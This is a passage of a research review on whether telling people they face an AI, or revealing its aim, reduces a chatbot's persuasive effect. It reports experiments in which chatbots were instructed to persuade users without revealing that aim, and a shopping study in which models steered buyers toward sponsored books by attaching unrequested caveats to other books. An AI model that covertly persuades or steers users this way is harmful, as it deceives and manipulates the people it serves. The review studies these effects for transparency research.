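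The wording of the labels may explain more, because Boissin and colleagues never said that the "expert" was human. If only the 45% who clearly referred to a human had believed the expert was human, an effect of 5.88 points on believers would have averaged 2.6 points across the group, which their experiment could easily have missed. If everyone except the 21% who suspected an AI had believed it, the average would have been 4.6 points, which they would probably have detected. The result therefore depends heavily on what the remaining third thought.

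The human's status, on the other hand, would predict the opposite pattern. Goel and colleagues found that an expert label reduced false beliefs more than an ordinary fellow participant label did, so one would expect Boissin and colleagues' "expert" to have the bigger advantage over an AI. Yet Ballot and colleagues found the advantage with a human described as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, none of them a medical authority. The advantage did not differ detectably between the three personas, but with about 60 people per persona, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

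Besides naming the personas, Ballot and colleagues made them more believable by adding artificial delays and giving them backstories, such as an exercise to train journalists in discussing complicated topics. They also ran the study only during office hours. A participant could reasonably see a trainee journalist as someone practising a conversation, with little interest in winning the argument. The 5.88 points therefore measure the effect of the whole human presentation, and just telling participants "you are talking to a human" might have a smaller effect.

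Ballot and colleagues instructed a second copy of Claude to make the text for both groups sound human by adding small grammatical errors, leaving out compliments and going straight to the counterarguments. This kept the writing comparable, but it may have made the AI-labelled partner seem odd, because people don't expect a chatbot to be blunt and make mistakes. Ballot and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the gap, since Boissin and colleagues found that a human style made no difference under either label.

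### Did the human seem more neutral?

People whose partner was labeled human rated that partner 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale. Ballot and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label effect this difference could explain. This kind of analysis multiplies how much the label changes a possible cause by how strongly that cause is related to the outcome. Among people with the same label, starting confidence and rating of how threatening the partner was, each extra point of neutrality went with 5.65 points less final confidence in the theory. Multiplying 0.68 by 5.65 gives about 3.9 points, or nearly two thirds of the 6.1-point label effect in this model. Once ratings of threat are also counted, 1.7 points of the label effect remain unexplained, and those could be chance (p = 0.36).

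Only the label was randomly assigned in this analysis. People rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, as they did the machine heuristic, so being persuaded may have made them see their partner as fairer. The analysis would then wrongly attribute the persuasion to perceived neutrality. The 87 missing doubters could also distort this result, because people who suspect that a supposed journalist is a chatbot are unlikely to rate it as unbiased. Ballot and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the AI seemed unusually biased or their three personas seemed unusually neutral.

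A better test is to randomly vary how neutral the persuader seems. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had people discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT over three rounds and varied how politically biased they believed it to be. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they thought it was biased. This makes Ballot and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but partisan bias is only one kind of bias, and the experiment doesn't show that calling a persuader human makes people think it is neutral.

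### Emotional and personal conversations

If labels matter most on sensitive subjects, they should matter in conversations about people's own lives. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, with a partner they had never met. The partner's answers came from either real students or Google's PaLM 2, and the researchers labelled the partner as human or AI regardless of who had written them. On a nine-point scale of closeness, the 334 participants averaged 4.17 with a human-labelled partner and 3.72 with an AI-labelled one (p = 0.028). Closeness still grew during the conversation when the partner was labelled as AI.

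When answers were labelled as human, PaLM 2's produced more closeness than the students' did (4.48 against 3.85). Judging from the published averages, both kinds of answer scored about 3.7 under the AI label. The title's claim that AI does better "only when labelled as human" is based on this pattern, but the interaction between author and label was not significant (p = 0.155), so the experiment doesn't establish that the label removed the AI's advantage. Exclusions are less of a concern than in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, because Kleinert and colleagues dropped only six people for doubting that the exchange was live, out of 359 recruited for the part of the research in which everyone was told the partner was human. They collected their data between March and June 2024, so a penalty for AI partners in personal conversation already existed then.

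The label changed what participants wrote as well as how they felt. They wrote an average of 182 words to an AI-labelled partner and 198 to a human-labelled one. Similarly, people in Boissin and colleagues' AI group used a slightly narrower vocabulary. Kleinert and colleagues had prepared every answer in advance, so a short reply couldn't affect what the partner wrote next, as it could with a chatbot that adapts to each reply. If someone tells such a chatbot less about themselves because it is labelled an AI, it has less material for a tailored argument. The label would then weaken persuasion partly by changing the message, an effect that experiments with fixed texts can't detect.

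Feeling close to a conversation partner is different from being persuaded by them, and people can think less of a partner without the conversation achieving less. Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, gave 110 people in Hong Kong a 50-minute session with a GPT-4 counselling chatbot and told half of them that the counsellor was human. That half rated the support at 7.12 out of 10, while those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34 (p = 0.009). Stress fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 6.42 to 5.75 under the human label and from 6.45 to 5.91 under the AI label. When Keung and So then told the first group the truth, their rating of the support fell to 6.61, but their stress did not rise again.

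This resembles the pattern with written messages, where an AI label lowered opinions of a text more clearly than it changed attitudes. But with 55 people in each group, Keung and So could have missed a moderate difference in stress relief. They also had no control group, so some of the relief may have come from time passing or simply from writing about a problem. They analysed only 110 of the 161 people they recruited, mostly because the others dropped out or chatted for less than 40 minutes.

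The penalty may also come from only some participants. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, then got a partner who did or didn't match their choice. Those who rated the AI above a human were mainly people who had chosen an AI and got one. When an AI system scored the chatbot's replies for empathy, matched and mismatched conversations did not differ significantly, so the better ratings probably came from how people saw their partner. People who seek out a chatbot for support may therefore react quite differently to the AI label than people who are assigned one in an experiment, and a random sample contains both kinds of people.

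## Does disclosing the AI's aim change more than disclosing that it is an AI?

People can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing what its operator wants them to think. Most of the experiments above varied only whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared a notice about a chatbot's identity with a notice that also revealed its aim. Only the notice that revealed the aim made the chatbot less persuasive.

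In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an AI had persuaded people in an earlier experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They also reused that experiment's most effective instructions. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach by a campaign promoting the policy.

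One group of 509 people got no notice. Another 494 saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The remaining 497 saw the same card, but also read which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to change their opinion without telling them so. They could also read a verbatim excerpt from those instructions and a note that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinion. Nobody could skip the card for the first ten seconds. The chatbot's server received no information about who had seen which notice, so the chatbot could react only to what people wrote.

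On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI notice and 6.3 with the notice revealing the AI's aim and instructions. After adjustment for people's starting views, revealing the aim and instructions reduced the rise by about half, or 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), compared with the AI notice alone.

No group had a neutral conversation, so these rises may include some drift. Equal drift in each group wouldn't affect the 6.83-point difference between the rises, but it would affect the percentage by which persuasion fell. If 2 points of each rise were drift, persuasion would have fallen from 11.1 points to 4.3, or about 60%.

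### What the equivalence test adds

After adjustment, the AI notice alone changed the rise by just 0.06 points. But if the estimate's 90% interval had run from −8 to 8 points, the notice might still have removed more than half of the chatbot's effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore set a bound of 3.7 points, about 0.15 standard deviations, before collecting data. They then ran two one-sided tests, which ruled out a loss or a gain of 3.7 points or more (p = 0.002 for the weaker result). This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, lies within 3.7 points of zero.

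The 3.7-point bound is fairly generous, since it is 29% of the rise without a notice. But the interval is much narrower than the test required, and the largest loss inside it is about 2 points, or 16% of the rise.

However, almost everyone recognized the AI without the notice. When asked whom they had talked to, 98% of those who had seen no notice said an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered an AI label. The equivalence result therefore applies to telling people something they already know. It doesn't conflict with Ballot and colleagues' finding that a chatbot did better when people believed it was human, because almost nobody in this experiment believed that.

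### What the notice about the aim changed

The 6.83-point loss reflects the combined effect of the aim, method, quoted instructions and concealment. The aim alone may not explain all of it, because people who saw no notice already scored about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of how far they recognised an attempt to persuade them. Those who saw the notice about the aim scored 0.57 points higher, a modest increase consistent with the persuasion knowledge model.

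People who read about the aim also argued back more. In a search of the transcripts, phrases such as "not convinced" appeared in 15.5% of their conversations, compared with 7.5% of those with the AI notice alone. They rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100. They weren't significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after measuring attitudes, so people may have reacted this way because they weren't persuaded, rather than the other way around.

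People who saw the notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on each seven-point scale. This harm to its reputation gives a campaign a reason not to disclose so much voluntarily. In practice, the notice might also stop people from starting a conversation, because they can ignore a real campaign, whereas participants had to complete two rounds of chat.

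Of the people who saw only the AI notice, 97.8% later recalled it, but only 79.1% of those who were also told the chatbot's aim recalled that disclosure. Without excluding anyone, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect on people who recalled the aim disclosure. This avoids the bias that exclusions may have caused in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. They divided a slightly different estimate of the average loss, 6.66 points, by 0.777, the difference between the groups in the share who recalled a disclosure of the aim, and got a loss of 8.57 points. The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who didn't recall it, although some of them may have read it, reacted to it and then forgotten it.

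Two of the paper's claims about how widely the effect holds need qualifying. The paper estimates a loss of persuasion on all 60 policies, but each policy had only about eight people per group, and the statistical model pulls such noisy estimates towards the average. The similar losses for the less persuasive half of the policies (6.2 points) and the more persuasive half (7.6) are more informative. The paper also reports no evidence that the effect depended on people's initial support for the policy, but it tested this for anger and counterarguing, not for how far people changed their minds.

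A smaller persuasive effect does not necessarily benefit the people who see the notice. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the notice mostly made people resist accurate information. They may still have been right to be cautious, because a campaign can mislead by presenting only the true facts that suit it.

### A disclosed aim that made little difference

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also disclosed a chatbot's aim in *Just the Facts*, but found no clear loss of persuasion. American adults chatted for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to talk them out of a conspiracy theory they believed. In the standard version, 333 people read that the purpose was to see how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. The 132 people in the "Overt" condition read the same text plus a sentence warning that the AI would try to persuade them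 that their belief was untrue.

Belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and 9.1 in the Overt condition. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the fall was 1.79 points smaller in the Overt condition. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a fall 6.11 points smaller and one 2.48 points larger in the Overt condition (the 95% credible interval).

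The interval includes losses of up to 56% of the standard effect, so the Overt condition alone does not firmly rule out a halving like the one in the British experiment. Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the chatbot kept at least half its effect, but only a 68% probability that it kept at least three quarters. They also report a Bayes factor of 6.5 to 1 in favour of no difference, which ranges from 3.5 to 13.4 under other reasonable assumptions about how large an effect is plausible in advance.

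In another condition of the same experiment, Costello and colleagues told 131 people that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other, which also disclosed the AI's aim. Belief fell by 11.9 points in this group, slightly more than in the standard version. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the average effect across both conditions was about 0.6 points smaller than the standard effect. The interval extends to a reduction of about 4 points, or just over a third of the standard effect.

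Together, these two groups make it unlikely that chance alone explains the difference from the British result. But besides disclosing an aim, an invitation to debate gives people permission to disagree and may make them feel that they have had a fair hearing.

### Why the two results might differ

The disclosures were very different. Costello and colleagues interpret their Overt condition as removing the AI's apparent neutrality, but it disclosed the AI's aim in one sentence of a longer paragraph that also asked people to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave no such reassurance. They kept their card on the screen for at least ten seconds and followed it with a banner, and a fifth of people still failed to recall what the card had disclosed. Fewer people probably noticed the single sentence in the Overt condition, which would have further diluted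 any effect on those who did.

The British participants learned that the chatbot had a goal and had been told to hide it, while the Americans learned only that it had a goal. An order to hide a goal suggests bad faith, so learning of the order could easily reduce trust more than learning of the goal. The ratings don't show how much this mattered. Participants' agreement that the chatbot had deceived them rose only slightly, from 1.74 to 2.02 on a seven-point scale, but people who have just read about an attempt to conceal something have no reason to feel that it fooled them.

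The two chatbots also appeared to serve different interests. The British participants thought a campaign was behind the conversation, and a campaign wants support for its policy whether or not the policy is good. The Americans were in what looked like academic research, where nobody had an obvious stake in the answer. The campaign was present in all three British groups, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have made the disclosed instructions look more suspicious.

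Finally, evidence can largely settle whether someone faked the moon landing, but not whether a country should adopt a policy. On a policy question, learning that a speaker has a goal gives people good reason to suspect they are hearing only one side. Costello and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, because facts mattered much more than persuasive intent. When they told GPT-4 to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by about as much as in the standard version (11.6 points). When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

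### Factual corrections from an AI that seems biased

However, what people learn about the source of a factual correction can affect how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists without making up evidence. Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the experiment varied what else they knew about it.

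One group saw only a waiting screen before the conversation. A second read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read a similar warning with details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Beside it was a photograph of Altman with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

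Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the simple warning about the opposing party and 0.86 with the version about Altman. The two warnings reduced the correction by 23% and 28% (95% intervals 9 to 35% and 16 to 40%). Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% gave it up entirely without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the version about Altman. Both warnings about the opposing party, which gave a specific reason to distrust the AI, weakened the correction significantly more than the general caution that AI can be wrong.

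People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, much as the British participants did when they learned the chatbot's aim. But DiGiuseppe and Robison disclosed a political leaning, not the instruction to persuade, and they chose economic topics on which American parties often disagree. Their result shows that people can discount a factual correction from a source they think is biased, but not that disclosing an aim would have the same effect on less political questions.

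The warnings also show that an accurate disclosure can mislead. DiGiuseppe and Robison used authentic photographs and factual statements about Altman, yet the warnings gave Democrats the impression that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans the impression that the same model leaned left. An evaluator who writes only that "participants were told about possible bias" would omit the most important detail, which is the direction of the bias suggested to each group.

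### A sponsored recommendation

If a sponsor with a stake in the outcome were enough to make disclosure effective, disclosure should also work in advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored. Most participants shopped with a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

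When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it had instructions to steer people towards them, 61.2% did. When people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the disclosure. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.47), but the published standard errors give an uncorrected 95% interval from a 12.5-point decrease to a 1.1-point increase. Steering raised the share by 34.4 points, so the disclosure removed an estimated 17% of that effect, and possibly as much as 36%. A moderate reduction is therefore plausible, but a reduction of half is unlikely.

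Salvi and colleagues also ran the version with disclosure in February 2026, about three weeks after the version without it. They recruited participants the same way for both, but the comparison is weaker than if they had randomly assigned people to the two versions within one experiment.

The "Sponsored" label may have had so little effect because it didn't reveal that the chatbot, besides praising sponsored books, was discouraging shoppers from choosing the others. Without disclosure, the chatbot attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 percentage points, and it behaved almost identically when the labels were present. Shoppers more often chose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats, but this is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics.

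Participants' choices at the end of the experiment support this explanation. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their decision after the researchers fully debriefed them. The share who kept the book fell by 5.0 percentage points among those who had seen the warning and labels, about as much as among those who had seen neither. Participants who had seen the labels apparently still learned something new from the debriefing. The stakes were low, though, since someone who gets a sponsored book they like has lost very little.

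### How the losses compare

The table shows how much of the chatbot's effect each disclosure removed. A negative loss means the effect was larger with the disclosure. In the shopping experiment, the effect is the increase over neutral descriptions with the sponsored books listed first. Except in the row on economic misconceptions, the percentages were calculated as if the effect without the disclosure were known exactly, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

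| Topic | What the disclosure added | Effect without it | Effect with it | Estimated loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK policies | Aim, method, quoted instructions and concealment | 13.1 points out of 100 | 6.3 points | 52% (34% to 71%) |
| Conspiracy theories | One sentence about the aim | 10.9 points out of 100 | 9.1 points | 16% (−23% to 56%) |
| Economic misconceptions | A leaning towards the opposing party, with details about Altman | 1.20 points out of 4 | 0.86 points | 28% (16% to 40%) |
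| Books | A warning and "Sponsored" labels | 34.4 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points | 17% (−3% to 36%) |

The largest loss followed the most detailed disclosure, which suggests that detail matters, but the experiments also differed in topic, country, AI model and outcome, and their intervals overlap. A better test would use one chatbot and one set of topics, and randomly assign people to read only the aim, the aim and the sponsor, or the full instructions with or without the order to conceal. None of these experiments included human persuaders, so they can't show whether the loss is specific to AI. People might resist a human canvasser just as much after reading the canvasser's instructions.

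### What an evaluator needs to record

An evaluator using Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could truthfully report that participants knew it was an AI and give its persuasive effect as either 13.1 or 6.3 points. Readers can interpret that number only if the evaluator records the exact words and images participants saw, when they saw them and for how long. The record should show whether participants learned the AI's aim, who was behind it, what methods it would use and whether it had instructions to hide anything.

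Evaluators should also record the AI's instructions, because telling an AI to conceal its aim can change what it says. When Salvi and colleagues told their models to hide the promotion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, largely because the models toned down their tactics. Evaluators should also record whether the AI knew about the disclosure. When the labels were present, the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which a chatbot that didn't know about the labels could not have done.

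Evaluators should ask participants separately whether they believed their partner was an AI and what they believed its aim was. Nearly everyone in the British experiment knew that their partner was an AI, but many fewer recalled being told its aim. Evaluators should ask these questions after measuring persuasion, so that the questions don't act as a disclosure, and should report results for all participants as well as for those who recalled the notice.

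An evaluation with a human baseline needs the same details about the human persuaders. If participants learn that the AI was instructed to change their minds but not that the human was, the comparison will mix the effect of that knowledge with the difference in persuasive skill.

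## What do people assume about the author when they are told nothing?

People who see no label still form a belief about who wrote a message, and that belief differs greatly between experiments. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment with written policy messages, 39% of readers who saw no label thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In the chatbot experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of people who saw no notice said they had talked to an AI. An experiment that compares an AI label with no label therefore compares it with whatever people already assumed, which may be that the author was an AI.

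### Measuring what people guessed

Medical researchers face a similar problem. In a blinded trial, patients aren't supposed to know whether they are getting the real treatment or a placebo, but some work it out. Researchers ask them to guess and summarise the answers with a blinding index. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of these. The one named after Bang dates from 2004 and gives each group in a trial its own value:

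Index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / everyone in the group

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number. In one trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues use as an example, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made an initial interpretation. For the 1,740 interpretations that came from the AI, they guessed correctly 557 times and wrongly 427 times, and answered "don't know" 756 times. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07, so the cardiologists could hardly tell who had made them.

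*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* applies a common rule to acupuncture trials. The rule treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. At 0.2 or above, the group counts as unblinded, and at −0.2 or below, most of those who guessed were wrong. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues warn against relying too much on such cut-offs.

The table applies the index to three groups who talked to an AI or read its writing without being told so.

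| Experiment | What people were told | Thought it was an AI (correct) | Thought it was a human | Unsure or unclear | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Nothing | 31% | 39% | 30% | −0.08 |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Nothing | 98% | 2% between this column and the next | | about 0.97 |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | 21% | 45% | 34% | −0.24 |

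Two of these values depend on assumptions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a combined 2% for "a human" and "not sure", so the second value could be anywhere from 0.96 to 0.98. The 34% in Boissin and colleagues' experiment wrote too little to classify, so they weren't necessarily unsure. The index would be −0.58 if all of them had assumed a human expert and 0.10 if all of them had suspected an AI.

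A group in which everyone is unsure scores 0 on the index, and so does a group split evenly between two firm beliefs. This weakness matters more for persuasion than for medicine. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, readers who saw no label scored close to 0, but 70% of them had an opinion about whether the author was an AI or a human. Their average shift in attitude therefore combines the reactions of people who thought the author was an AI, people who thought it was a human and people who didn't know.

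A comparison of AI with human persuaders also needs the index for both groups. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who got real acupuncture guessed that it was real, giving an index of 1, the value for a complete failure of blinding. But 19 of the 21 patients who got the sham treatment also thought theirs was real. Because beliefs were nearly the same in both groups, they can explain little of any difference in outcome. Similarly, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, about 94% of readers thought a human had written the text, whether the author was a human or an AI. The index would be roughly −0.9 for the AI's messages and 0.9 for the human ones, yet the comparison was fair with respect to beliefs about the author.

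### What the guesses imply for a label that makes no difference

If a label works only by changing who people think wrote a text, it has no effect on people whose belief it doesn't change, including those who overlook it. Dividing the label's average effect by the share of people whose belief it changed therefore estimates its effect on those people.

In Gallegos and colleagues' study, the AI label raised the share of readers who believed the author was an AI from 31% to at most 94.6%, or by about 64 percentage points. Dividing the interval for the label's effect compared with no label (−1.73 to 1.96 points) by 0.64 gives an interval of about −2.7 to 3.1 points for the people whose belief changed. The null result is still informative about the effect of believing the author is an AI, but it is about a third less precise than it first appears. The calculation counts unsure readers as not believing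 this, although some of them presumably half suspected it.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice raised the share of participants who believed their partner was an AI only from 98% to 99%. Estimating the effect of that belief therefore means dividing the interval for the notice's effect, about 2 points either way, by 0.01. The result is 200 points either way on a 100-point scale, so their equivalence test provides no evidence about whether believing that one's partner is an AI affects persuasion.

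Boissin and colleagues' result falls in between. Between 45% and 79% of their "expert" group believed they were dealing with a human, so the study would have measured any real effect of that belief at about half to four fifths of its true size.

### How people recognise an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the transcripts and found no conversation in which their chatbot called itself an AI without prompting. They suggest that people recognised it as an AI by its polished style and the amount of information it supplied. Those who wrongly remembered an AI label may have assumed there was one because they had recognised the chatbot as an AI.

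Speed can also suggest that the author is an AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI answered faster than any person could type. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it persuaded people by 4.2 points less. This may be because it seemed more human, or because the limits also reduced the amount of evidence it could present, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider the source of its advantage. Delaying the long replies without shortening them would help to separate the two explanations.

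But longer text isn't always a sign of an AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold short written debates with either another participant or GPT-4. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more. About three in four of the people who faced GPT-4 identified it correctly. GPT-4 used more analytical language than the humans, and its text was harder to read. Participants tended to attribute easy text to a human.

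That success rate overstates how well people could spot an AI. About 75% of those who debated GPT-4 said their opponent was an AI, but so did 48% of those who debated a person. The other 52% of that second group guessed correctly, which is no better than chance. The index is about 0.50 for the people who faced GPT-4 and 0.04 for those who faced a human.

Some of the 48% may have been at least partly right, because participants recruited online sometimes get an AI to write for them. Salvi and colleagues excluded 20 debates in which a participant had clearly done this, but they may have missed others. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, detection software flagged 92 of the 1,500 participants for AI-written text.

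The 98% in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment needs the same caution. The experiment had no human partners, so nobody knows how many people would have called a well-informed human campaigner a chatbot. The figure shows what people believed, which is what matters for interpreting the label, but it doesn't show that they could tell an AI from a person. It also doesn't show that an AI can't pass as human. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot passed as human with about two thirds of the people who were told it was human.

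Images may offer fewer clues than conversations. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded brain activity in 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces and found no clear difference in response. They conclude that the faces themselves carried no reliable sign of their origin. However, they had tried to choose AI faces that an earlier group consistently recognised as synthetic, and people's gaze rested on these faces for shorter periods however they were labelled. The similar brain responses therefore don't show that viewers would have guessed wrongly if asked.

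### Debaters who thought their opponent was an AI

Salvi and colleagues also looked at whether participants' guesses about their opponent were related to persuasion. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some of the human and AI opponents received personal details about the participants, such as their age and political affiliation.

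The odds of moving closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher when people debated a GPT-4 that had these details than when they debated a human who didn't (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but they withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

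After the debate, participants said whether they thought their opponent was a human or an AI. Those who said "AI" had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than those who said "human" (95% interval 3% to 83%). On its face, this suggests that people yield more readily to a machine. Salvi and colleagues say this may be because admitting defeat is easier when no person is there to see it.

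They also give the opposite explanation, that strong arguments made people think their opponent was an AI. A small tendency of this kind would be enough to explain the result. Suppose that 100 people are persuaded and 100 are not, and that their beliefs about the opponent have no influence on this. Afterwards, 78 of the persuaded people guess "AI", compared with 72 of the others, because strong arguments make that guess slightly more likely.

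| | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 78 | 22 |
| Not persuaded | 72 | 28 |

If 78 of 100 persuaded people and 72 of 100 unpersuaded people guess "AI", the odds of having been persuaded are 78 to 72 among those who guessed "AI" and 22 to 28 among those who guessed "human". The first odds are 38% higher, almost exactly the difference Salvi and colleagues found. A gap of six percentage points between how persuaded and unpersuaded people guess can therefore produce the whole correlation, even when belief about the author has no effect on persuasion.

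A third factor could also affect both answers. Someone who admires AI, for example, may be more open to its style of argument and quicker to recognise it. Recruiting more participants wouldn't solve any of these problems, because it would only measure the same ambiguous correlation more precisely. Researchers can solve them by assigning the belief at random, as they do when they vary the label. Ballot and colleagues did this, and their chatbot was more persuasive to people who thought it was human, the reverse of the pattern among the debaters. The topics differed, and removing doubters may have inflated their result, but a correlation with guesses is clearly a poor substitute for an experiment with labels.

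The same problem limits a common way of checking whether beliefs about the opponent explain an AI's advantage, which is to adjust for people's guesses in the statistical model. When Salvi and colleagues did this, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details fell only from 81% to 70%, and they concluded that these beliefs can't explain it. But if being persuaded changes the guess, adjusting for the guess can bias the estimate in either direction.

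A rough calculation supports their conclusion without that adjustment. People who debated GPT-4 were about 27 percentage points more likely than people who debated a human to think their opponent was an AI. Even if that belief caused a 37% increase in the odds of agreement, the 27-point gap would raise those odds by only about 9%.

### When people expect a mixture

People's assumptions about a text can also depend on what else they think they might have been shown. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed Americans profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves. In the first study, half of the 389 people included in the analysis believed that an AI system had written every profile, after watching a short video of the supposed system. The other half believed the hosts had written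 them all. Each group gave the hosts an average of 66.64 out of 100 for trustworthiness.

In the second study, people heard that an AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more they suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Jakesch and colleagues call this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. But this is another correlation between two judgements by the same person, and people may have suspected an AI because the profile already seemed untrustworthy.

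The third study addressed that problem. In a pretest, 80 other people rated how likely each of 100 profiles was to be AI-written, and Jakesch and colleagues kept the 15 that seemed most AI-like and the 15 that seemed most human. New participants then rated five of each kind. The researchers randomly assigned them to believe either that the hosts had written every profile or that the set was a mixture. Some of those who expected a mixture saw labels, and others guessed the author before rating each host. The averages below were calculated from the published regression.

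| What participants believed or did | Trust in "human" profiles | Trust in "AI" profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote everything | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixture, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Mixture, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Mixture, guessed the author first | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

People trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more when they thought humans had written everything, and less when they expected a mixture. The difference changed by 3.1 points without labels, 4.4 with labels and 5.0 when people guessed first. The result without labels is the least certain, because it was significant only in the model that accounted for some people being more trusting than others.

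But these figures don't fully support the claim that people distrust AI writing *only* in a mixture. With labels, the AI-like profiles scored just 2.4 points lower than they did among people who thought hosts had written everything. Nearly half of the 4.4-point change came from higher scores for the "human" profiles. The 2.4-point fall has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could be chance, and the first study was so small that it could have missed a fall of about 2 points. The third study does clearly show that people rank AI profiles below human ones when they see both. This could be because seeing both kinds makes the author seem relevant, as Jakesch and colleagues argue, or because ratings reveal small preferences more reliably when people compare things directly.

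Either explanation matters for tests of persuasion, in which each person usually reads one message or talks to one partner. Participants who know that everyone in the study is talking to an AI resemble the people in the first study. Those who hear that their partner could be a human or an AI are in a situation closer to the mixture. Salvi and colleagues created that expectation, perhaps unavoidably, when they told participants that their goal was not to work out which one their opponent was. However, Jakesch and colleagues measured trust in a host, not whether people accepted an argument. It is still unknown whether expecting a mixture makes an AI less persuasive.

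The third study also shows why researchers can't solve the problem with guesses by asking for them earlier. The gap was largest among people who guessed first, though not clearly larger than with labels, so being asked to guess may make people warier. Researchers can instead have different people do the guessing, as Jakesch and colleagues did in their pretest. This shows how readers in general perceive a text without affecting the people whose attitudes are being measured, but it doesn't show what any one of those people believed.

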